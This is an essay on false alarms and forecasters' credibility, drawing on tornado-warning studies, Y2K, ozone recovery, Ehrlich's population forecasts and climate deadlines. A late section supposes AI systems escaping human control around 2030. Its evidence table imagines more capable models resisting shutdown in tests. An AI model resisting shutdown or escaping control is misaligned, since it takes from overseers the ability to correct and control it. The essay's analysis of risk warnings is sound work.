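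The main evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), an online survey of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The true figure did not predict whether people reported acting on a past tornado alert. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who go to the shelter notice when no tornado comes. Asked about future warnings, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen and follow directions, and 44% said it would make them more critical. These are people's predictions about their own behavior, and they may be flattering.

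### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor's team asked about very recent behavior, Lim's asked about older behavior and intentions, and LeClerc and Joslyn watched people make choices for small cash prizes. Lim and colleagues also had little variation in false alarm rates. About 30% of the people they surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm, and most of the other counties had rates nearly as high. If people stop responding when the rate is somewhere between 50% and 80%, comparing counties at 85% with counties at 100% would not detect it.

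Another difference is whether people learn that an alarm was false. The students saw the temperature after every decision. Tornado warnings reach everyone in an area, but Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody announces afterward that no tornado touched down, or why. A resident who spent twenty minutes in the basement may reasonably assume that a tornado hit the next town.

Together the studies suggest a moderate cry-wolf effect that is strongest when people learn the outcome, as they do in the laboratory. An advocacy group that publishes a date faces similar conditions, because its opponents will publicize a miss. But its task is otherwise harder than a weather service's. Everyone knows that tornadoes happen, and sheltering from one takes a few minutes. A group that wants to halt an industry is asking for a much greater sacrifice to prevent a disaster that no one has ever seen.

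The public also judges why an alarm was false. When Trainor and his colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of that second group said forecasters had lied. The odds calculation misses this distinction because it uses only the stated chance and the outcome. A group that published its reasons beforehand has a better chance of persuading people that its warning was reasonable.

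### Why audiences hear the confident version

A forecast's stated probability would soften a miss, but it tends not to reach the public. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may therefore be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". If websites mostly repeat one activist who is certain and overlook nine researchers who are not, the public may trust all ten less when the activist turns out to be wrong.

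Rode and Fischbeck also argue that presenting scientists as unanimous can make a threat seem more serious but the scientists less credible. One plausible reason is that listeners who hear no dissent cannot tell whether the scientists reached the same view independently. A missed prediction also discredits all of the scientists at once if they were presented as unanimous.

People can only ever see apocalyptic forecasts fail. If a forecast that everyone will die by 2035 comes true, nobody will be left to record it, so any record of such forecasts contains only misses, however large the danger was. Philosophers dispute how much such a record should count. The problem is less severe for a disaster that most people would survive, and a group can reduce it by also predicting smaller events that should come first.

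### What experts say after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and found that experts who miss usually have a defense ready. One defense in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is that only the timing was off. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes others, including the near miss and "I made the right mistake", meaning that it is better to be safe than sorry. Leland Jensen used two of the same defenses when he claimed that his date for nuclear war was slightly off and that he had a duty to warn.

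The common defense that "only the timing was off" is fair if the forecaster said beforehand that the date was uncertain and events have since moved in the predicted direction, but not if it would work equally well in every future year. Calling the forecast "the right mistake" may justify having taken precautions, but it doesn't show that a stated probability of 90% was accurate. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for such defenses, the experts who had used them, mostly people who explain events with one big idea, still did worse than the others. Almost none of them said that a rival's failed forecast should get the same allowance for a near miss.

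According to Collins, some forecasters who began the study confident in their own ability sounded by the end like radical skeptics about forecasting in general. A campaign that defends a missed date this way undermines its next one, because if nobody can forecast such things, listeners have no reason to believe the new date either.

### Could ninety-nine false alarms be worth it?

Some people who worry about AI argue that a false alarm is nothing to be ashamed of. They reason that if a wolf would eat a hundred sheep, and chasing it off takes work worth one sheep, the village should turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. It could answer up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf without losing more than it saves. The boy in the fable lied, but most of an honest shepherd's warnings will also come to nothing if he reports small chances. On this view, neighbors who mock him after one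 quiet night are making a mistake, and they scare other people out of mentioning real dangers.

The logic is sound, but it assumes that the people who must respond face the same losses and burdens as the person who gives the warning. If losing the sheep would be a hundred times as bad as turning out for the shepherd but only ten times as bad for his neighbors, they should stop turning out once there are more than nine false alarms per wolf, even if he still has good reason to shout. A group that calls for a pause in AI development is in the shepherd's position, since the companies would bear most of the cost. The argument also assumes that the precaution works. If turning out saves only half the sheep, even villagers with as much at stake as the shepherd should respond only when the chance of a wolf is at least 2%, which allows at most 49 false alarms per wolf.

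The weakest premise is that people will keep responding. Suppose each false alarm reduces the response by 10%. After seven false alarms, fewer than half of the villagers turn out, and after twenty, about 12% do. After 99, only 0.003% do, so practically nobody would come for the wolf that was supposed to justify the earlier false alarms.

Because a false alarm weakens the response to later ones, the first alarm also needs a higher chance of a wolf to be worth giving. Suppose the village is certain to face a wolf later, when a full turnout would save a hundred sheep. A false alarm now would cut that turnout by a tenth, so ten more sheep would die. If the chance of a wolf tonight is 10%, turning out saves ten sheep on average and loses one, for a gain of nine. But there is a 90% chance that the alarm is false and ten sheep die later as a result, for an average loss of nine. The village breaks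 even at a chance of about 10%, ten times the original threshold, and the number of worthwhile false alarms per wolf falls from 99 to about nine.

The 10% decline is invented and probably too steep for tornadoes. Americans have had roughly three false alarms for every real tornado, and many still take shelter. If Lim and colleagues are right, false alarms hardly reduce response, and the original argument holds almost unchanged. The calculation mainly shows that even a modest loss of response changes the answer a great deal, so comparing the cost of the disaster with the cost of the precaution cannot settle the matter.

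People who make the wolf argument would remedy the loss of trust by keeping score. If the shepherd states the probability of a wolf each time and the neighbors write it down, honest low estimates do little harm to his credibility. If he gave a 2% chance on each of fifty nights and no wolf came, a listener's confidence in him would fall from 50% to about 29%, assuming the alternative is that the true chance was 0.2% each night. One failed warning at 90% would do more damage. But low estimates are also hard to test, because fifty quiet nights reveal little about whether 2% was right. A group that has published four dated forecasts of a catastrophe in twenty years does not yet have a useful score.

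Staying quiet to protect credibility also carries risks. Mackie's *‘Deaf Ears’* (2016) describes how emergency agencies that fear warning fatigue can be tempted to play down a flood or bushfire, or to delay the warning. The least cautious aid in the road-salting experiment also understated the danger, and students ignored its advice. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), cited by Trainor and colleagues, found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, were associated with lower trust in the National Weather Service. A group that protects its credibility by waiting until it is sure may warn people too late.

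### The argument over short AI timelines

In 2023, prominent AI scientists and company heads were warning the public that AI could cause human extinction. Some people who shared the concern thought this public attention had come too early. They expected dangerous AI to be more than ten years away, but the public was hearing that it was close. They feared that the alarm would look silly by 2028, embarrassing politicians who had staked their reputations on it, and that advocates would have used up their goodwill by the time the danger became acute. They recommended saying plainly that the date was unknown and might be decades off.

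One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive and unsettling things in the meantime, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been about nothing. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, which supports this reply so far. But visible progress may not protect the people who gave the warning. Others answered at the time that the public might use powerful systems every day, benefit from them, see no catastrophe and decide the systems were harmless.

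Critics already accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf because companies keep releasing new models and the world has not ended. The accusation often treats a call for precautions as a prediction. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 mainly because it feared misinformation and similar misuse, yet people now cite the delay as a failed prophecy of doom. Advocates have also given critics better grounds. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society proposed strict safeguards for a class of models that it thought could threaten human survival if badly misaligned. The class began at 10^23 arithmetic operations of training, and companies had already released models above that level without disaster. The proposal set no date, so it cannot count as a missed forecast. It could still damage its supporters' credibility, because a listener who learns that such models have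 been in use for years will wonder how carefully they chose the threshold.

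## Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm

A self-defeating prediction is a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose a geologist warns that a dam will burst in the spring, engineers reinforce it over the winter, and the dam holds. It would also have held if it had been sound all along, so a successful campaign can leave the same public record as a mistaken one. The geologist might have had a better reputation if the engineers had ignored the warning and the dam had burst.

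Once people have acted to prevent a predicted disaster, the date passing without one is very weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose an onlooker thinks a dam is equally likely to be weak or sound. A weak dam has a 90% chance of bursting by the predicted date if nobody touches it and a 10% chance if engineers reinforce it, while a sound dam never bursts. If nobody touches the dam and it holds, the onlooker's confidence that it was weak should fall from 50% to about 9%. If engineers reinforced it first, that confidence should fall only to about 47%.

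The onlooker needs other evidence. The engineers may have found serious cracks while they worked. If such cracks are eight times as likely in a weak dam as in a sound one, finding them raises the probability that the dam was weak from 47% to about 88%. The onlooker could also check whether similar dams burst where nobody reinforced them, whether this one had leaked in an earlier flood (a near miss), and at what water level a physical model of it fails.

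### What the year-2000 bug would have broken

The dispute over the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, depends on evidence of this kind. Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017) explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that programs would then go wrong whenever they sorted dates, compared them or counted the days between them. A bank card that expired in 2000 would seem almost a century out of date. Some clocks in personal computers and factory controllers would also fail to roll over correctly.

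Engineers warned about Y2K in articles and speeches during the 1990s. By 1997 most audit firms were telling clients to get their critical systems certified. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he had a professional stake in the issue. Some survivalists and religious writers expected civilization to collapse.

The officials in charge of the Y2K response were calmer than people now remember. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that "the world as we knew it would end" if all work had stopped two years before January 1, 2000. But because the work was continuing, the US government had predicted that there would be no major national failures. Government Executive (December 1999) reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body under UN auspices, expected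 only a moderate impact. The quiet New Year was consistent with both the conditional warning and the mild forecasts.

The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, according to a Commerce Department estimate cited in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion to $500 billion or more and are little better than guesses.

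### What the repairs turned up

Some of the faults that engineers found were serious. Thomas describes a 1998 test in which a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Los Angeles County told Koskinen's office that about 60% of its computerized systems would have stopped.

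At the end of 1996, a related fault shut down an aluminum plant and damaged its equipment because the control program could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. The staff alerted a sister plant in Tasmania that ran the same software, and its operators switched to manual control in time to avoid the same damage. Because the plants shared the software and only one was warned, comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on the value of a warning.

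But the repairs also showed that engineers had greatly overestimated one part of the danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2% to 3% of the chips inside machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only about three of those had a problem.

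Hundreds of systems failed after the date, mostly in minor ways. A bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. The Pentagon lost two and a half hours of satellite intelligence because of a faulty repair. In the worst case on Thomas's list, a program in British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. Thomas also lists 15 reactor shutdowns, which is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's record of small faults in non-safety systems.

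Any count of failures depends on who is counting. According to *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan required its institutions to report every glitch that could be related to Y2K, while most other countries probably asked only for serious ones. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there.

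### The places that did little

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) makes the main case that most Y2K spending was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country confined its repairs to critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, as did many schools and small firms in English-speaking countries. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, but little went wrong in either country.

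Quiggin also thought the outcome was predictable by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, that ratio implied none in 2000 either. This argument is weaker if firms had first repaired the systems that would fail first, though Quiggin points out that some poorly prepared organizations had already started their 2000 fiscal year without trouble. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and fixed the rest only if they failed. Few managers had a reason to propose this, because they would be blamed for any failure, while a manager who overspent could say the repairs had prevented failures.

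A survey by the computer scientist Ross Anderson supports Quiggin, and he finished it three weeks before 1 January 2000, so it is free of hindsight. Concern about the bug had helped persuade Anderson to buy a country house with a well, and in July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%. Then more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges of Cambridge University checked their equipment. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson 1999) reports that none of the faults they found would have seriously harmed the university's operations if everyone had ignored them until January.

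Officials replied that the unprepared places had received much of the benefit of other people's repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) pointed out that repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents. Late starters also knew what they could ignore, such as elevators, which engineers had tested for about a year before concluding that they were safe. Many poorer countries still ran their power and telephone systems on analog equipment that didn't use dates. Italy had also done more than it seemed. Thomas cites figures from the center that put Italy's spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States.

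The same reply applies to Cambridge. Manufacturers had supplied patches for all the university's expensive equipment that needed them. Anderson excluded those machines when he concluded that nothing in the remaining "hard core" would have caused a catastrophe. His survey is therefore good evidence that Cambridge's own efforts achieved little, but much weaker evidence about the manufacturers' efforts.

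Quiggin answers that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done the same. That is sound advice for one country but not for all of them, because someone had to test equipment such as elevators first. Large organizations also could not have waited. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999.

Cheaper tools don't explain everything, though. The center adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems, and the resulting index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. For Bulgaria, the Senate committee recorded only that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. Most plausibly, Y2K was several dangers under one name. Repairs probably prevented severe trouble in banks, payrolls and other large data systems. The feared collapse of power grids was mostly a false alarm,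 and many small firms could safely have waited. It is unclear how much of the money went to each danger, because no government carried out a serious evaluation afterward.

### What became of the people who warned

The organizations closed almost at once. The Senate committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close a day later. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion stayed until the end of March to watch for leap-year problems, then closed too (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000). Their founders had meant them to be temporary, so closing did not mean they had failed. But it left few people whose job included defending the work or finding out which parts had been necessary.

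The warning's reputation suffered just as fast. By January 6, Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, was already answering people who said that computer consultants had invented the bug. Everybody saw how this warning turned out, unlike the tornado warnings in the cry-wolf studies. The host of History Fix's *Y2K with Peter de Jager*, who was 11 at the time, remembers deciding that same New Year's Day that it had been a hoax. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, observed that self-described global-warming skeptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K effort beforehand, then regularly cited its quiet end when arguing against expert warnings. Thomas disagrees with Quiggin about the repairs but makes the same complaint.

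Some of the people who gave warnings had contributed to this. Thomas concedes that equipment sellers exaggerated the threat, and that some of the exaggeration was meant to draw attention to necessary work. Umpleby, a management scholar, describes a manager on a large British project who privately expected small effects but kept quiet so that his superiors would stay committed. His silence probably helped get the repairs done, but it also meant that when little happened, his superiors had no record that anyone had predicted this.

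### Why the ozone layer is a clearer case

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased the gases out. Here, too, the worst did not happen, but scientists can describe in some detail what the treaty prevented.

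*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) models a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs. That world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone layer by 2065, Newman said at a meeting covered in Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. The result depends on how fast CFC production would have grown, which nobody can observe. But scientists can check the chemistry in such models against the real atmosphere, and they could see the damage beginning, because an ozone hole had opened over Antarctica before the treaty took effect.

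They can also measure the cause as it shrinks. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances high above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, and gives about 2066 as the expected recovery date there. Y2K left no comparable record, because programmers overwrote the faulty code and firms had no incentive to publish what they had found in it.

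Even with such good evidence, a single year can mislead. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, blamed the weather and said the long-term recovery was still on track. That explanation is convincing only because people have kept measuring ozone for decades. WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to keep measuring it is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

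### The test, and a slower AI

To show that it prevented a disaster, a campaign needs evidence that people acted before the date, that their action reduced the supposed cause, and that the cause would otherwise have done the harm. The ozone campaign can show all of this. Y2K's defenders can show that people acted and removed a great many faults, but they can show for only some kinds of system that the faults would have done great harm.

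Suppose forecasters say in 2027 that AI systems will escape human control around the end of 2030 if companies keep up their current pace. Governments respond with limits that halve the speed of progress from the start of 2028. This is a far greater slowdown than the one the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026, which was a delay of at least six weeks to one training run. When 2030 ends, AI systems are still under human control.

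At half speed, AI makes only a year and a half of progress in three years. At the end of 2030 it is therefore where the forecasters had expected it to be in the middle of 2029, a point at which they expected control to still hold. The absence of a disaster by the end of 2030 is hardly evidence against their forecast, and it isn't evidence for it either. The slowdown also hasn't yet prevented a disaster, because by itself it only postpones the danger, whereas a date field stays fixed once a programmer has corrected it. If the forecasters were right, control would fail around the end of 2033 with the limits still in place, or by mid-2032 if governments lifted them at the start of 2031. To prevent the disaster, researchers would have to use the extra time to find and fix whatever would have gone wrong.

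The same kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter.

| What to check | Suggests the danger was real | Suggests a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | AI stayed below the level that the forecasters had called dangerous (this only keeps the question open) | AI reached that level anyway, with no special safeguards, and did no harm |
| Faults found in tests | More capable models resist shutdown more often, and ordinary fixes do not stop them | Testers search hard and find little, or simple fixes work |
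| Near misses | Systems get out of control and people stop them partly by luck | Routine safeguards stop every incident early |
| Developers who did not slow down | They lose control of systems at the level in question | They run such systems for years without trouble |

The comparison with other developers would be the hardest to use. A developer whose models were years behind would be like Bulgaria, with too little of the technology to be at risk. One that copied safety methods from the companies that slowed down would be like Italy. If an unrestricted developer lost control of a dangerous system, the harm might spread to the countries that had slowed down, leaving no protected group for comparison.

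AI researchers also have no equivalent of atmospheric chemistry. They can extrapolate how capable AI systems will become, but have no well-tested model for predicting when a capable one would escape control. The argument in 2031 would probably resemble the one over Y2K more than the one over ozone, and it would depend heavily on what testers had found by then. The slowdown's supporters would have a good case if testers had found many serious faults, but if testers had searched hard and found few, skeptics could reasonably conclude that there would have been no disaster by that date even without the slowdown.

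## Reframing: changing the claim and keeping the cause

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen on time, a group that can't show it prevented the disaster can give a later date, warn of a different disaster, point to different victims, ask for a different remedy, or stop giving dates. Sociologists use "frame" for a movement's account of what is wrong, what should be done and why people should act. Reframing means changing that account while keeping the cause. Between them, campaigners against population growth and global warming have tried all five options. Their experience suggests that reframing can keep an organization alive without repairing its record as a forecaster.

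### The parts of a frame

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for getting it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. For the satellite group, the diagnosis might be that careless operators leave dead satellites in orbit, and the remedy might be a fund for removing them. The motivation might be "We have until 2035, and your letter could change a vote." A date usually belongs to the motivation, so a group can often change the date without changing the diagnosis or the remedy.

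Urgency can also discourage people. Benford found that American nuclear disarmament activists in the 1980s gave four kinds of reason for acting: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and people had a duty to act. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could achieve anything. They compensated by appealing to duty, which doesn't depend on the odds of success. A group that shortens its timeline may therefore demoralize its own members long before the predicted date.

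Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) described four ways in which a movement brings its frame closer to what potential supporters already think:

- Bridging links the movement to people who already agree with it but work on something else. West German campaigners against the World Bank did this with peace, ecology and women's groups.
- Amplification stresses a value or belief that the audience already holds, often in a slogan.
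- Extension adds issues that potential supporters care about to the movement's original one.
- Transformation replaces an old understanding of the problem with a new one.

Extension and transformation are the most useful after a slip because they change what the movement claims, but they are also risky. Benford and Snow cite studies in which extending a frame led to quarrels over ideological purity and over which group should handle which issue. They also write that a frame's credibility depends on whether its claims are consistent with one another and with the group's conduct, whether they seem to fit events, and whether the people making them have some standing. A missed date damages the fit with events. A clumsy reframing repairs that fit but damages consistency, because critics can put the old statement next to the new one.

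The theory describes these changes better than it predicts which will work. Benford (1997) complained that the field lacked systematic empirical studies, and three years later he and Snow noted that research on framing contests was often nearly circular, treating the winners' frame as the most resonant because they had won. The best test they cite covers 15 organizations of homeless people in eight American cities, though none of the organizations had a missed forecast to explain. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy appeared in more of the combinations of factors that led to success than any other condition did.

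### The famines of the 1970s

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife Anne. It opened, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not come. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) attributes this mainly to the Green Revolution, in which governments and research institutes spread high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery through developing countries.

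Kovarik also lists a prediction that England "will not exist in the year 2000". According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Ehrlich actually said he would "take even money" on it, which implies a 50% chance. England's survival alone does not refute that estimate, although it was absurdly high. Retellings left out the odds, much as the newspaper turned the satellite group's 40% into a certainty, and a *New York Times* columnist was still joking about England in 2015.

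One of Ehrlich's defenses of the book was that the Green Revolution had only postponed the famine. Norman Borlaug, a leader of the Green Revolution, had called it a temporary reprieve in his 1970 Nobel lecture, so Ehrlich didn't invent this argument after the fact. But the reprieve has lasted more than fifty years, and according to Our World in Data, food supply per person has risen since the 1980s.

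Another defense was to count the deaths over a longer period. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* quotes a letter to the *New York Times* in which Ehrlich wrote that "conservatively 200 million people have starved to death" since 1968. The letter cites a report from 2004, so the deaths were spread over at least 36 years, or about 5.5 million a year. His prediction of "hundreds of millions" in one decade would require at least 20 million a year. Five million deaths a year is terrible, but it fits chronic hunger rather than the sudden collapse he had predicted.

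Ehrlich also changed the feared outcome. In 2009 he said that *The Population Bomb* had been "way too optimistic", because climate change and toxic pollution were putting ever more strain on the planet. This change was easy to make under a formula that he and the physicist John Holdren published in 1971, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence (consumption per person) times technology. Population remains a cause in the formula whether the harm is hunger, smog or warming. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) objects that affluence is total consumption divided by population. Substituting this into the formula cancels population and leaves total consumption times technology. The algebra is correct, but population still matters because total consumption depends on how many people are consuming. The formula is weak as a warning because it gives no date or threshold, so no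 particular year could count against it.

### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich once accepted a test with a date. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome any shortage, let him choose raw materials to bet on. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each. Simon would pay him any increase in the basket's inflation-adjusted price by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. All five prices fell, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. They never agreed on terms for a rematch.

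People still cite the bet as proof that resources are not running out, but Simon was lucky in his decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. Simon was probably still right about the century. Ehrlich's average gain over 25-year periods was only 13.8%, or roughly half a percent a year, much less than one would expect if the metals were running out. Our World in Data points out that prices have shown little long-run trend, even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel.

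Ehrlich had mainly warned about food, and over a longer period than the bet's ten years. He said he would have preferred an environmental measure to metal prices. The bet was a poor test of his views, since neither outcome would have shown much about famine, but by accepting it he gave his critics a clear defeat that they could cite for decades.

### From population control to women's rights

Ehrlich and two colleagues founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG) in 1968 to turn readers of the book into activists. The group urged American couples to stop at two children, and it grew from a few hundred members to 36,000 by May 1971, according to the encyclopedia entry *Zero population growth*. The predicted famines did not come. Yet *Zero Population Growth* (Snell, 2003), a student history that cites the group's own magazine, puts membership at over 50,000 in December 1998. The group, now called Population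 Connection, claims more than 30,000. These figures don't cover the years in between, and the group may have changed whom it counts, but the missed date clearly did not destroy it.

The movement's political influence declined for reasons well beyond the forecast. The historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation in 2018, pointed to the fight over abortion after 1973, abuses under China's one-child policy, and economists who no longer saw population growth as a burden. He also cited white liberals' risk of looking racist as immigration made up a growing share of American population growth. He thought the book itself might have harmed the movement.

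The remedy had become a bigger embarrassment than the missed date. Ehrlich had been willing to consider compulsory sterilization, and *Reflections on the changing nature of the population movement* describes how some governments went on to use forced sterilization, cash incentives and community quotas for contraceptive use. Human-rights and women's health groups objected strongly. At the UN's 1994 population conference in Cairo, the prevailing view turned against demographic targets and toward family planning for the sake of women's own health and rights. In this frame transformation, the people in need of help changed from future famine victims to women who could not get contraception, and the remedy became giving them a choice, whatever the effect on the birth rate.

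ZPG adapted slowly. In the group's own account, *Whatever Happened to "ZPG?"*, Starkey (2017) recalls that after Cairo some people took the name to mean that the group wanted zero people. Some schools became reluctant to host its lessons, journalists called less often, and meetings with members of Congress were harder to get. In 2002, after focus groups with its members, ZPG changed its name to Population Connection. Starkey reports that the new name "reopened doors" and that the mission never changed. The group had also linked its message to the concerns of allies who cared about reproductive rights for other reasons. InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of the group, lists Planned Parenthood and the American Civil Liberties Union among its longstanding partners.

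The change made the group somewhat less forceful. Starkey concedes that some members still prefer the old name because it sounded more urgent, and Snell observes that the group backed away from the two-child limit to win broader support and had become "tamer". The group was still making excuses for the forecast in 2026. Nater (2026) admits in *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* that the book's assumptions about agriculture were wrong, but blames an "unforeseeable" boost in crop yields. Hoff says optimists were already pointing to those rising yields when the book came out.

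### One hundred months, then twelve years

Climate campaigners have mostly changed the date. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that the world had 100 months to act. Sample (2008), in *'100 months' to stop overheating*, reported that after that time it would be "no longer likely" that the world could avoid 2°C of warming. No Right Turn's *Climate change* (2008) quotes the think tank's method, which combined current greenhouse gas levels, the growth of emissions and the highest concentration it considered safe. Even just before the deadline there would be a one-third chance of exceeding 2°C. When the 100 months ended in December 2016, the chance of staying within 2°C would therefore fall below about two in three, and nobody should have expected to see anything happen.

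The campaign sounded much more dramatic than that. Its website had a ticking clock (Common Dreams, 2008), and news reports referred to runaway warming. Andrew Simms, the think tank's policy director, said that the issue had "a missing ingredient of urgency", a frank description of motivational framing. This framing helped hold an alliance together. In Tax Research UK's *100 months to save the world*, a fellow member with Simms of a group that wanted a "Green New Deal" of public investment wrote that he was not an environmentalist but was convinced.

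Less than two years after the 100 months ran out, campaigners had a new deadline. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that in scenarios limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. School strikers and supporters of an American Green New Deal turned this into "12 years left". Wagner and Samaras called the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right" in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*

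The two campaigns' deadlines were confusing to anyone who had followed both. In 2008 campaigners said the world had until 2016 to keep a likely chance of staying under 2°C, but in 2018 they said it had 12 years to meet a stricter limit. The two counts came from different organizations and used different odds. Scientists had also added about 300 billion tons, or roughly seven years of emissions at the 2018 rate, to their estimate of how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit. The IPCC explained the revision in its report, but the slogans were too short to include it, so the public mostly heard a new deadline announced after the old one had passed.

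Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, argued that the IPCC should take responsibility for the rhetoric its report had set off and openly challenge the deadline. HotWhopper (2019), a blog that rebuts climate skeptics, defended deadlines on the grounds that near dates prompt planning and distant ones do not, and that if the world misses a deadline, the fault lies with governments, not the scientists who gave warning. This is a good defense of 2030 as a campaign deadline, but it does not help with people who took 2030 as the date of the disaster. By 2031, they will expect to have seen a catastrophe that the IPCC never predicted for 2030. The public correction that Asayama and colleagues wanted would reduce urgency somewhat now but avoid much of that problem.

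The 1.5°C limit itself has since begun to slip. By the WMO's figures, 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. One hot year did not breach the Paris agreement's limit, which refers to an average over a couple of decades, but in October 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that overshooting it had become inevitable. Many campaigners stressed that every tenth of a degree still mattered. They had largely stopped describing 1.5°C as the point where disaster begins and instead described harm that grows as the world warms, which gives supporters a reason to continue after the limit is passed. Others spoke of exceeding 1.5°C and then bringing temperatures back down. The IPCC had already included such scenarios in its 2018 report, but they depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air at a scale that nobody has achieved. With either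 message, campaigners lose the clear pass-or-fail test that had made 1.5°C useful for putting pressure on governments.

### A clock that gives no date

The Doomsday Clock can't miss a predicted date because it doesn't give one. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published it since 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight as the catastrophe. The artist who designed it set the hands at seven minutes to midnight mostly because that looked right. Experts have since moved them as far back as 17 minutes to midnight, in 1991, and as close as 85 seconds, in January 2026. The *Bulletin* has also widened the clock's scope from nuclear war to include climate change, biological threats and AI.

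Critics object that the Clock cannot be wrong, and as a forecast it can't, because a setting of 85 seconds gives no probability and no year. The odds calculation from the tornado and satellite examples therefore can't be applied to it, so the Clock neither loses nor gains credibility that way, however long the world survives. Its settings can still look inconsistent with one another. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the hands stood at seven minutes to midnight, which would make that month far safer than 2026. The *Bulletin* answers that the crisis ended before anyone could reset the Clock, and that the Clock tracks slower changes. That is reasonable, but it means the Clock can't be used to identify the most dangerous weeks.

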